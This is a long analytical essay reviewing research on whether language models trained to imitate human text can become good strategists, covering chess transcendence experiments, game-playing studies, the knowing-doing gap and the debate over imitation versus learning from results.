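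In *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) used a game similar to Risk, in which players try to conquer a map. They gave models 50 personalities and asked them to set priorities for play, such as whether to attack the player with the most territory. When the models chose the priorities directly, the personalities made little difference. In another version, the model first answered a questionnaire in character, responding to statements such as "I prefer to spread my influence to less contested or peripheral regions". A fixed formula then turned its answers into priorities. With this extra step, models given personalities that suggested strategic thinking won more.

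So the models could describe how a strategist would approach the game, but needed help to use that description when playing. The researchers provided some of that help by editing the questionnaire and linking each statement to particular priorities. Licato and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which personas did not improve scores on exam questions, and in which role-playing made reasoning worse on some tests.

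*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports a more favourable result, in which a chess model did best with prompts that called it a grandmaster and restricted it to a list of legal moves. The list may account for most of the improvement, since it prevents illegal moves.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared many prompts for forecasting, where answers can be checked against events. One prompt was written by a superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record of predicting events. None of the prompts changed accuracy once the researchers corrected for the number they had tried. Before this correction, the superforecaster's prompt did slightly worse than the control.

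Conditioning may still be useful despite these weak effects. Chatbots have already been trained further to give good answers, so they may do about as well as they can without being told to be experts. *Principled Personas* (2025) argues that models should behave this way, and that an expert persona should at least do no harm. A model that has only learned to imitate might have more to gain, as Karvonen's did. But in the tests above, calling a chatbot a great strategist is more likely to change how its advice sounds than how good it is.

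### Connecting plans to their results

Defenders of training on text can reply that historians and writers of business case studies have already connected many decisions to their consequences. A model may also learn about a plan from one document and its failure from another, and combine the two when someone asks. Today's chatbots can explain what Napoleon hoped to achieve in Moscow and how the campaign ended.

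Allie provides some evidence that a model can learn from final results alone which situations are promising. It learned to predict moves and also to estimate who would win from each position, although nobody told it which moves were good. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* reports that these estimates predicted the winner about as well as those of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. But all 91 million of Allie's games included their results, and there were enough of them for luck to average out. Its success therefore doesn't show that a model could do the same with a board paper and a set of accounts published five years later.

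A language model probably learns the connection between a plan and its outcome well for famous decisions, because so many authors describe both. The connection is likely to be much weaker for the ordinary decisions that would be most useful for estimating averages. A company that opens a branch in another city may mention the plan in one report and the closure in another, and never discuss them together. If no later text depends on the connection, learning it does little to improve the model's predictions.

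Even a model that knows how a plan ended won't necessarily use this knowledge when it writes a new one. Imitation teaches it to write what the planners wrote before they knew the result. Training that rewards a model for the results of its own actions could change this. Without such training, the user has to prompt the model to consider past results. If a model had connected every decision in the invented example to its payoff, it could work out that gambles average 5 and safe moves 10. It would be more likely to do so if the user asked what usually follows from each option than if they asked for a plan that earned 100.

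## How a text predictor can outperform the people it learned from

Yudkowsky argued that predicting a text can be harder than writing it, which suggests that a model trained to match what people wrote could become more capable than any of them. Researchers have since built small models that outperform everyone they learned from, at chess and on artificial collections of facts. The conditions that made this possible hold for some strategic writing, but often not in the cases that matter most.

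### Predicting people and being one of them

Suppose a web page has many lines, each listing a number followed by its two prime factors, such as 8,051 followed by 83 and 97. The page's author only had to multiply the primes. A model predicting the line sees the product first, so it has to find the factors, which is much harder.

Yudkowsky sees the same asymmetry in ordinary writing. A writer may spend days on a paragraph that the model has to predict word by word, with a fixed amount of computation for each word. People also make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistakes an author will make requires knowing that author very well. Yudkowsky compares this to an actress who reproduces all the errors of an error-prone character but wouldn't necessarily make them herself. This is why he calls language models predictors rather than imitators. Their training is still imitation in the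 sense used here, but a perfect score would require more than human intelligence.

Several critics accepted that imitation sets no ceiling at the human level, but objected that a training goal is weak evidence of what a model will learn. Wanting to predict lottery numbers, for example, doesn't make a person able to. A model also has limited capacity, and using it to predict an author's random slips would be wasteful. Systematic errors are worth predicting, but often the way that takes the least capacity is to reproduce the reasoning behind them. A model might then predict an overconfident general by reasoning like one, and its judgment would be no better than the general's.

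Another critic pointed out that even a superb predictor should write what people would have written, because anything cleverer would be a prediction error. Yudkowsky replied that the argument was meant only to refute the claim that copying human text cannot make an AI smarter than the text. It does refute that claim, but it doesn't establish how far training gets, or whether a model that could outthink a general would do so when asked for a plan.

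How much strategic judgment a text predictor needs depends heavily on the kind of text. A general writes a memoir after the outcome is known, so predicting the next sentence mostly takes knowledge of the general's vanity, rivals and usual excuses. But if a model reading a newspaper report of a battle knows only what happened up to that morning, it has to forecast the battle to predict the word that names the winner. Better forecasts continue to lower the model's loss well past the human level.

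However, the reward is small. Suppose the report has 500 words and costs the model about 2 bits per word, or 1,000 bits in all. The armies look evenly matched to an ordinary reader, but a first-rate strategist would correctly give one side an 80 percent chance. A model that thinks the chances are even has a surprisal of 1 bit at the winner's name. A model with the strategist's judgment would average

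$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72$$

bits there, so superb judgment about the battle saves 0.28 bits in 1,000. Learning the newspaper's house style could easily save more. The model may also have learned the result from another document already, in which case remembering it works better than forecasting it. Small savings do add up over millions of documents, so a large model may still learn some forecasting this way. It would be surprising, though, if pretraining put much of its effort there.

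### Low temperature as a majority vote

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, study a more modest way of beating one's teachers, which doesn't require the model to understand anything that they don't. They define transcendence as the case in which a model trained only by imitation scores higher than its best demonstrator:

$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

Here $f_1, \dots, f_k$ are the demonstrators, $\hat f$ is the model, and $R$ is the average score. In this setting, every demonstrator is equally likely to be the one who responds to a given situation. The model has unlimited data and can learn any pattern.

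Even this ideal model cannot transcend if it simply draws its actions from the probabilities it has learned. Those probabilities are the average of the demonstrators' own, so its score is the average of their scores:

$$\hat f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i)$$

An average cannot exceed its largest member. A model that learns from one player who scores 70 and four who score 50 will score 54.

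Lowering the temperature changes this. The usual method is to raise each probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescale the results to add up to one. If a model gives three moves probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, a temperature of 0.25 turns them into about 87, 11 and 2 percent. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely move approaches 100 percent. Zhang and colleagues show that this amounts to taking a vote among the demonstrators and choosing the most popular action. They prove that a model can transcend its demonstrators at low temperatures exactly when choosing the most popular action in each situation scores higher overall than the best demonstrator.

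A model can outperform its teacher even when it has only one. If a player knows the best of ten moves but picks at random 40 percent of the time, the best move gets 64 percent of the probability and each of the others 4 percent, so a model trained on that player's moves and run at a temperature near zero always plays the best move. The same method works with a group of specialists. If five people each know a different field perfectly and guess among ten answers in the other four, each is right 28 percent of the time overall. But when their answers to any one question are pooled, the right answer gets 28 percent of the probability and each wrong one only 8 percent, so the most probable answer is always right.

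### A chess model that beat its players

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on a collection of about a billion chess games people played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained small models to predict the next character in a game's written record. Their input did not include a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300, and a third up to 1500.

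Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels. A model lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move within five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. They did not outperform the best players in their training data when they drew moves from the unaltered probabilities. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the best players in its data even at the lowest temperature.

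Weak players often play sensibly until they make one large blunder. If others in the same position would have avoided that blunder, the vote removes it. The results fit this account. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but the gains were concentrated in a few positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23 to 30 percent.

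Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because the players it learned from were too alike. On this view, a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but the mistakes that separate a 1500 player from a 2000 player aren't random. Most 1500 players lack the same knowledge, so a vote among them can't supply it. To check this, the researchers measured how much players' moves varied in positions that came up more than 100 times. As they expected, moves varied most among players rated up to 1000 and least among those rated up to 1500.

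This is thin evidence, because it compares only three collections of games and covers mostly openings and endgames. The other two models also stopped at about 1500, so that may have been as well as a model of this size could play without seeing the board. The main result doesn't depend on the explanation. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions human experts could not devise.

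### Experts who know different things

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform even the best of the people it learned from. The first is voting, which the paper calls denoising. In selection, the model gives each question the answer of whoever knows that subject. In generalization, it combines what different people know to answer a question that none of them could.

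The effect of selection depends on how much each person writes about each subject. Suppose an admiral is right about naval questions 90 percent of the time and financial ones 30 percent of the time, and a banker is the reverse. Each averages 60 percent across the two subjects. If both write equally often about both subjects, a model that matches their writing is also right 60 percent of the time. But if each produces 80 percent of the text in their own field, the model is right 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 percent of the time, with no change in sampling temperature. If those shares are reversed, its accuracy falls to 42 percent.

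For two authors $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that this kind of transcendence requires

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_a(x)$ is how well $a$ does on question $x$ and $g(a \mid x)$ is $a$'s share of the text about it. In words, authors have to write more where they are better than the others. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the admiral were better at finance too, the banker's writing could only drag the model below the admiral's level.

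Abreu and colleagues tested all three with a large network of made-up facts about fictional people and places, which no model could know in advance. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs about these facts and made some errors. In the denoising test, 100 experts each knew only 20 percent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature zero, but only about 20 percent at temperature 1. In the selection test, experts knew as little as 1 percent of the facts. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

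Generalization, tested with two-step questions, was harder. For example, one expert knows who founded a company, another knows where the founder was born, and someone asks for the birthplace of the company's founder. The model had learned nearly all the single facts, but it answered only 34 percent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. When it wrote out the intermediate step first, it answered more than 60 percent correctly. Writing out that step splits the question into two easier ones, each of which some expert could have answered.

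### When only 40 percent of authors are right

People who write about strategy make correlated errors, so the vote can favor a wrong answer. Suppose 40 percent of authors answer a question correctly. The effect of a low temperature then depends on how the other 60 percent answer.

| What the other authors write | Model is right at temperature 1 | Model is right near zero |
|---|---|---|
| Six errors, 10 percent each | 40 percent of the time | Always |
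| Two errors, 30 percent each | 40 percent of the time | Always |
| Two errors, 45 and 15 percent | 40 percent of the time | Never |
| One shared error, 60 percent | 40 percent of the time | Never |

The authors are equally competent in all four rows. The vote succeeds as long as no single error is more common than the correct answer, so a model can do well where most people are wrong if their errors differ. If they share an error, lowering the temperature removes the correct answers along with the noise.

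A language model at a temperature near zero picks the most likely next piece of text, which may not lead to the most popular plan. Suppose 40 percent of writers recommend "hold the town", while 20 percent each recommend "attack from the north", "attack from the south" and "attack at night". Holding the town is the most popular plan, but 60 percent of the recommendations begin with "attack", so the model will write "attack" and end up with one of the less popular plans. This matters less in chess, where a move is only a few characters long. One way around the problem is to sample many complete answers and choose the most common one. Abreu and colleagues cite studies in which this kind of voting improved performance.

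### Doctrine, expertise and combined lessons

Some errors in strategic writing probably do cancel out. Analysts who estimate the same army's fuel needs may make different mistakes, and a model trained on many such estimates could be more reliable than most of the analysts. Larger errors are less likely to cancel because strategists often learn from the same sources. Officers of one army attend the same staff college, and managers read the same few bestsellers. Admirers of Bonaparte's victories near Mantua, for example, would all have agreed with each other, so combining their views would not have corrected an error they shared.

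A wider range of authors helps more than a larger number of similar ones. French, Russian and Chinese officers may each have a blind spot that the others lack, and a model trained on several centuries of writing in many languages draws on more varied opinion than any general's staff. But views that appear in more text get more weight, even if they all come from one school of thought. If one country's business press publishes ten times as much as the rest of the world's combined, the model will usually favor the ideas fashionable in that country's press.

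An opponent who adapts creates another problem. Suppose commanders attack on the left 60 percent of the time and on the right 40 percent of the time, partly to be unpredictable. At a temperature near zero, the model always attacks on the left, and an enemy who notices will be waiting there. The chess experiment could not reveal this weakness, because Stockfish doesn't adapt to its opponents' habits. A low temperature can also do harm when the demonstrators had information that the model lacks, as in the earlier ambush example.

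It is hard to say whether strategic writing meets the condition for selection. Supply officers write mostly about supply, and merger lawyers about mergers. But the people who know most about a current operation usually cannot publish, and a company whose strategy is working has good reason to keep quiet about it. Successful people are also invited to comment on other subjects, so a famous chief executive may write as much about geopolitics as about running a factory. Measuring how well output matches competence would require knowing who was right, which is rarely clear from the record of strategic decisions.

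Generalization would be the most valuable of the three for strategy. Clausewitz's plan for Mantua resembles the answer to a two-step question, because it combined the facts of 1796 with siege methods from a century earlier. A model that has read about both could combine them too, especially if it writes out its reasoning.

The comparison is limited because combining two true facts about a company's founder always produces another true fact, but a plan that combines two sound lessons can still be terrible. Every question the model had to work out in Abreu and colleagues' experiment had a correct answer, whereas books on the two periods don't settle whether the old siege lines would have held in 1796.

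### The pull of the common view

Voting can lift a chess model above the players it learned from, but it looks much less attractive to someone who wants an original strategy. In *Mean Articulation Machines*, McBride argues that language models reproduce what people typically write on a subject. "Mean" is a metaphor, since the models don't compute an average. In McBride's account, they give common ideas most of the probability, and the sampling methods then discard much of the rest.

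McBride arranges strategic tasks by how far they depart from common text. Summarising documents, pooling the views of customers and staff, and applying a standard framework to a company are easy. Drawing analogies with other industries is slightly harder. The tasks furthest from common text are deciding under real uncertainty, planning over long periods, and finding a true idea that contradicts several things everybody believes. McBride cites tests from 2023 as evidence that how often a task appears in text matters more than how difficult it is. Models could decode a message that shifted every letter 13 places along the alphabet, a common puzzle online, but failed when the shift was 2 or 8. Those models are long out of date, but the tests illustrate McBride's point.

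McBride's main business example is the iPhone. In 2006 nearly everyone in the industry expected a good phone to have physical keys, a removable battery, a plastic screen and a simple operating system, and expected an expensive one to use the new 3G networks. Apple's phone went against all five expectations. McBride thinks a model trained on everything written by 2006 would have proposed something like a better BlackBerry.

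That seems right for a model that is only asked for a good phone. A user could also tell the model to reject the accepted view, but McBride answers that the user would have to know which accepted views to reject, and in favour of what. A model told in 2006 to ignore convention might have designed a phone with no screen.

But people find that question just as hard, and the iPhone is misleading evidence of how well they answer it, because most companies that defied their industry and failed never became case studies. McBride can reply that stakes matter as well as averages, since one iPhone may be worth more than hundreds of sensible routine decisions. A model that made routine decisions well but missed every opportunity of that size could be a poor strategist for a company like Apple, though a good one for most of its suppliers.

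Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School argues that most strategy combines existing ideas, in a debate published as *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026). His example is the Wright brothers, who built on 30 years of other people's research and failures. If he is right, the tasks at McBride's far end are rarer than theories of strategy suggest, and selection and generalization cover a good part of the rest.

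AI systems have already made breakthroughs in mathematics, which disproves McBride's further claim that models with the current architecture will never make scientific breakthroughs. But their training went beyond imitation, and people can check a proof line by line, which nobody could have done with the design of a phone in 2006.

### Whether prediction can only look backward

In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) make the related objection that models predict from past data, while people form theories about things for which there is little or no data yet and then run experiments to produce it. The Wright brothers, for instance, broke the problem of flight into lift, propulsion and steering, so they knew what to test.

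Felin and Holweg imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything anyone had written by then. If asked about Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun, its answer would be that Galileo was deluded, because texts that put the Earth at the centre vastly outnumbered the others. The astronomer Tycho Brahe had published popular works on astrology, and Felin and Holweg think the model's output would have been more likely to support those than Galileo. On their account, when such a model's output is true, it is only because the truth happened to be the more common claim.

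This is the bottom row of the table above, and a model that adopted the majority view in its training text would get it wrong. Most educated people in 1633 also got it wrong, so the example shows that the model would not have matched Galileo, which is a high standard. The example also treats all text as opinion. A predictor that had to fill in tables of newly observed planetary positions would gain from a better theory of the planets, however many textbooks disagreed. Felin and Holweg note that the old system predicted the planets' movements remarkably well, so the gain might have been small. Strategy has fewer such tables than astronomy. The closest equivalents are casualty returns, market shares and election results, which make up a tiny part of what people write about strategy.

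In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, Felin returns to the argument with what looks like a real version of the experiment. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained models only on text from before certain dates, such as 1913 and 1946. Felin says that these models repeat the dominant beliefs of their time and have nothing useful to say about the future, but he reports no test of this. It would be well worth asking the 1913 model for the probabilities of various events in 1914 and comparing its answers with forecasts that people published at the time.

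Felin also cites a study by Bonelli of venture capitalists who adopted machine learning tools. They became better at picking companies that resembled past successes, but less likely to back the unusual ones that became rare, very large successes. This supports the objection more directly, although the tools were predictive analytics software, not language models that had read about strategy. Felin also cites a study by Gius, which found that disagreement among the judges of start-ups was the best predictor of success. If that holds more widely, running a model at a temperature near zero loses valuable information, because the output shows the most likely opinion but not how likely the alternatives were.

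The model's probabilities still contain the disagreement, and a user can ask the model to show it. James Evans, a sociologist in the same debate, wants AI systems to show people their conflicting views instead of one polished recommendation. In experiments by Evans and colleagues, people given a single credible answer felt confident but were poor at telling true new information from false. They did better when they watched AI systems with opposing biases argue.

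Felipe Csaszar replies to Felin and Holweg that people, too, have only past experience to learn from. Csaszar expects AI to find new strategies by searching through enormous numbers of possibilities, by having several models criticise one another's plans, and by combining language models with other kinds of program. Chess programs found strong moves by searching, even though they could evaluate positions only roughly, because they could examine so many of them.

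Felin responds that almost all of the possible combinations are useless, and that a search needs some way to tell which ones are worth pursuing. Csaszar largely agrees that this is difficult, and says AI can learn strategy only if researchers find ways to verify whether a strategy is good. A chess program can improve its judgment of positions by playing against itself, but a language model that has only read about strategy would have to judge new plans by what people wrote about old ones. If those writers shared an error, the model would probably approve plans that repeat it.

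## Reading about strategy, copying moves and practising with feedback

A language model can read more about strategy than any person, but Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that most of this text is the wrong kind. For most tasks, people have left descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of the steps they took to do the task well. Reed compares learning from such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) presents this as progress towards AI research's old ambition of creating programs that learn "for themselves from first principles".

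Reed's example is Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. Claude writes persuasively about the game but isn't great at playing it. Reed attributes this to training that favours advice that looks good over strategies that win. Being able to predict text about an activity can be far from being able to do it, as with predicting every word of a presidential biography and winning the presidency. Computer code is the main exception, because the text of a program is the program, so predicting it well is already most of the job.

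Strategy falls somewhere between the two. An ultimatum, a takeover offer or an order to attack is itself a text, so archives contain some of the moves, but they record much less reliably what the author could see at the time and what the move led to. In a game, researchers can record all of this along with the score, so they can compare reading about a task, copying people's moves and practising.

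### Learning a war game from its manual

In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2012) gave a game-playing program the official manual of Civilization II, a strategy game in which players found cities, develop technologies and try to conquer the map. The manual has 2,083 sentences, including tips such as building cities on grassland with a river running through it.

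At each turn, the program simulated 500 continuations of the game, each 20 turns long, and adjusted its neural network according to the scores. The network had to pick out the sentence most relevant to the situation, work out which words described actions and which described the surroundings, and favour actions that matched the sentence. It started with a grammatical analysis of the manual and the names of objects in the game. It learned everything else about how to use the manual from the simulated scores.

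The opponent was the game's built-in AI, which follows fixed rules.

| Version of the program | Won within 100 turns | Won when games ran to the end |
|---|---|---|
| No manual, simple model | 17.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| No manual, neural network | 26.1 percent | 31.5 percent |
| Manual with its words shuffled | 40.3 percent | not reported |
| Real manual | 53.7 percent | 65.4 percent |

The manual roughly doubled the win rate, but about half of the improvement in the shorter games also appeared with a nonsensical manual, probably because the version with text used a larger network. The real manual added another 13 percentage points.

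The figures for completed games replace higher ones that Branavan and colleagues had published earlier. They had discovered that the game crashed more often when their program was losing, which removed defeats from the count. This was a small case of survivorship bias, and it misled the researchers even though they controlled every game.

The manual helped mostly at the beginning. A version that stopped using it after 50 turns won 53.3 percent of the shorter games, practically the same as the full version. The manual was written for first-time players, so it is of little use once a game is under way. All versions settled on the same basic plan of building an army quickly and overrunning the neighbours, and differed mainly in how well they learned it. The manual helped the program learn one good plan faster, against an opponent that never adapts.

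Every version of the program that read the manual also played the game, so the experiment didn't measure what reading alone would have achieved. The program also practised a great deal, simulating 50,000 continuations in every 100-turn game. A board considering an acquisition might read an equally good manual, but it can't try out the purchase before deciding.

### Learning chess from books and commentary

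*Learning to Play Chess from Textbooks (LEAP)* (Alrdahi and Batista-Navarro, 2023) describes earlier work in which a model learned to judge chess moves from the tone of written comments about them. A conventional chess program used these judgments in its search and won 81 percent of 100 games against a random player and the program DeepChess. So commentary carries some usable information about which moves are good. But the search was ordinary chess programming, and beating an opponent that moves at random takes very little skill.

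Alrdahi and Batista-Navarro took 1,164 sentences about 91 games from Edward Lasker's textbook *Chess Strategy* and trained models to tell whether a sentence was positive or negative about a move. The best model scored 68 percent on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken labels. The models were tested only on reading and never had to choose a move.

It was hard even as a reading test, because Lasker often leaves out what a learner would need. For example, he writes that Black seems to have enough protection with a knight and a bishop, but doesn't say which of them should move. Other sentences discuss what would happen if the pieces stood differently, and a program could easily mistake these for advice about the current position.

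Alrdahi and Batista-Navarro (2024), in *Aspect-based Sentiment Evaluation of Chess Moves (ASSESS)*, then used the text to rate individual moves and compared the ratings with Stockfish's predictions. For moves that the text praised, Stockfish predicted a draw more often than a win. They interpret the overall pattern as a sign that text can help evaluate moves, which seems generous. Lasker also wrote mostly about good moves, so 437 of the 723 labelled examples were positive. Until the researchers balanced the examples, their model did well mainly by calling moves good.

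Current language models understand text much better than the small ones in these experiments, and would probably have little trouble with Lasker's prose. But a model may not act on good advice even if it understands it.

### From a correct calculation to a good choice

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simple game. A player has 50 presses to earn as much as possible from several buttons, each of which pays a random amount around its own fixed average. Pressing the best button so far earns money now, while pressing another might reveal a better one. A company faces a similar choice between its established market and an untested one.

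There is a good rule for this game, called upper confidence bound. In a common version, the player presses the button with the highest value of

$$U_a = \bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_a}}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the average that button $a$ has paid so far, $N_a$ is how often the player has pressed it, and $t$ is the total number of presses. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. If one button has averaged 0.5 over 20 presses and another 0.3 over two, their values are about 1.06 and 2.06, so the rule says to find out more about the second. A button that nobody has pressed gets priority over both.

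Schmied and colleagues told Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight Google model, to write out the rule, do the calculation and then act on it. The calculation gave the right button 87 percent of the time, but the model both calculated correctly and pressed that button in only about 21 percent of turns. In another 58 percent, it calculated correctly but pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. Researchers call this failure to act on a correct calculation the knowing-doing gap.

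When the models chose for themselves, they also stopped exploring too early. With ten buttons, the larger models tried about 65 percent of them in 50 turns, and without written reasoning all the models tried only about 25 percent. The smallest model repeated the most frequent button in the history 96 percent of the time, even if that button gave low rewards. The largest did so only 14 percent of the time. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this habit may come from pretraining, and we would expect it from a system that has learned to continue a pattern.

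Training on results helped the smallest model, which tried more buttons and repeated itself less after the researchers rewarded it for what its presses earned. After training on tic-tac-toe, its average score against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win scores 1. Against a program that plays perfectly, it went from losing nearly every game to drawing. Adding a reward for untried buttons raised the share of buttons it tried from 50 to 70 percent. But the researchers measured the knowing-doing gap in the largest model and trained the two smaller ones, so these gains are only indirect evidence that practice closes the gap.

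Copying also worked. Models that imitated 32,000 recorded games by a program following the rule did about as well as the rule itself. Imitation was therefore enough when the player being copied was close to optimal and the record included everything that player had seen, but few collections of strategic writing meet either condition.

### Unused information about the opponent

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied games that, unlike button games, have an opponent. These included a form of poker and a repeated game with two options per round. In the repeated game, the opponent chose between its options with fixed probabilities that the model had to estimate from past rounds. Suppose option A earns 8 points if the opponent goes left and 2 if it goes right, while option B always earns 5. If the opponent has gone left in seven rounds out of ten,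 A is the better choice because its expected value is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 points.

Sobotka and colleagues trained simple statistical tools, called probes, to extract estimates of the opponent's habits from the internal activity of three open-weight models. In four of five tasks, these estimates were more accurate than the models' written answers. The models also made poor use of the estimates. Choosing the best reply to them would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 percent of repeated games. Llama 3.1 70B closed only 34 percent of the gap between random and ideal play, and acting on its internal estimate would have closed 96 percent of the rest.

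In this game, a good estimate of the opponent's habits is little more than a count of its past moves. A probe given only the visible history did nearly as well as one given the model's internal activity. The models had no hidden insight into their opponents and failed to use information that anyone could have got by counting.

Writing the internal estimate into the prompt changed what the models did but didn't reliably raise their payoffs, so part of the difficulty was turning an estimate into an action. However, the main prompt for the repeated game called for only a single letter, and models that can reason in writing first may well do better.

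When a model had to combine several inferences to identify its opponent's type, accuracy fell from above 75 percent to below 65 percent. The models also updated their estimates less and less correctly as a game went on, and the first and latest moves were the easiest to recover from their internal activity. An opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and end of a negotiation and cheating in the middle.

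Sobotka and colleagues found qualitatively similar behaviour in base models, which have had only the first stage of training. This suggests that imitation leaves the gap in place and that later training to be a helpful assistant did not create it.

### Copying moves compared with practice

In 2017, DeepMind compared two Go networks of the same design. It trained one to predict the moves of strong human players. The other, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. The first network played better early on, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training, despite being worse at predicting professional players' moves.

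AlphaGo Zero's training did include a kind of imitation. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations, which usually led to a better choice than the network's first guess. Training then reduced the quantity

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

where $\pi_a$ is how much the search favoured move $a$, $p_a$ is the probability the network gave it, $z$ is the result of the game, and $v$ is the result that the network had predicted. (The full formula also has a term that keeps the network's weights small.)

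The second part is the same cross-entropy loss that text predictors minimise, but here the network learns to imitate the program's own search, which gets stronger as the network does. The first part corrects the network's expectations against actual results. A model trained on generals' memoirs gets neither benefit, because the generals don't improve during training and no battle takes place to correct the model's expectations.

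Copying alone can still produce strong play. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned StarCraft II, a fast war game in which players cannot see most of what the enemy is doing. After imitating nearly a million recorded human games, it ranked above about 84 percent of human players. Further training on the results of its own games then raised that to above 99.8 percent. Small chess models have outplayed the people they imitated. But all these systems learned from complete, move-by-move recordings of games, which are a much better record than any archive of wars or mergers.

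The record can also include an expert rating of each move. Alrdahi and Batista-Navarro cite a model that learned from 10 million chess games in which the Stockfish engine had rated the possible moves. The model's developers claimed that it could reach grandmaster strength without search. Foreign policy has nothing like Stockfish to rate the options that a minister rejected.

Practice against oneself has its own weakness when a game has more than two sides. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe and need alliances to make progress. Researchers at Meta trained a program to play a version without conversation, using no human games. It was superhuman at a two-player variant, but in the seven-player game its style of play was incompatible with that of programs trained on human games.

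When there are several sides, a good move depends on what the others regard as a threat or a fair offer. A program that practises only against copies of itself will learn their conventions rather than the human ones found in human records. Most real strategy also involves several parties with their own habits and expectations, so imitation may teach something that self-play would miss.

### Imitation as a starting point

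Richard Sutton was more critical of imitation in a September 2025 interview with AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen if someone acts on it. The model has no goal in the outside world, so no outcome can show that what it wrote was wrong. He therefore denied that such a model is even a good starting point, because knowledge can serve as one only if it can later be checked against some truth. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

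Patel replied the next month that imitation and training on results work well together. A reward can only reinforce successes that occur. A model that writes a correct proof once in a thousand attempts gives its trainers something to reward, but one that starts from random letters will never write a proof. Patel also pointed out that the original AlphaGo started from human games and still became superhuman, though AlphaZero later surpassed it. On this view, human data helps training get started and does little harm.

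Patel has since turned out to be right in mathematics, where models that began by predicting human text have proved major open conjectures. But proofs are easy to check. In strategy, Patel's reply depends on having something to reward after imitation has given the model a head start, so Sutton's objection still applies wherever nobody can find out whether the advice was good.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) is fairly pessimistic about the short term. He describes a supply chain of companies that build environments for training models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that AI companies wouldn't need these environments if they were close to a system that learned the way people do. Reed makes a similar observation about Mechanize, one of the suppliers, where an engineer may spend a week on an environment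 that fixes a single failure.

Early in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but that forecast changed in November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, partly because of AI's progress in fields where answers can be checked and evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research.

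Patel has not come to believe that reading is enough. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel still says that today's models lack basic learning abilities, and dismisses the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already do all white-collar work. Patel now expects that automated researchers will find better ways of learning, and that skill in every other field will soon follow. Reed disputes that last step.

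### Feedback in war, politics and business

If reading becomes skill through training on results, that skill depends heavily on which results are available. Each field has some quick feedback, but it is usually about small decisions.

| Field | Feedback within days or weeks | Feedback that takes years or never comes |
|---|---|---|
| War | Whether a drone hit its target, who won an exercise | Whether the campaign achieved its political aim |
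| Politics | Polls, donations, votes on a bill | Whether the policy worked, whether a threat deterred anyone |
| Business | Sales after a price change, replies to an advertisement | Whether an acquisition or a new factory paid off |

Pricing decisions can produce far more feedback than acquisitions. In the earlier calculation, recognising a slightly better decision-maker took about 616 comparable decisions. A retailer with 616 shops could get that many results from one pricing experiment in a week, although they wouldn't be fully independent, because the shops share an economy. A company that makes two large acquisitions a year would need about 300 years.

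Much of the useful data also belongs to people outside the AI companies. Reed doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most, and thinks that those who hold it have more bargaining power than they realise. A model that learned faster from each example wouldn't solve this problem, because it would still need examples to learn from. Reed concludes that AI companies will have to put their models to work throughout the economy, or run their own businesses, to get the feedback they need.

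### Whether simulation can supply the missing practice

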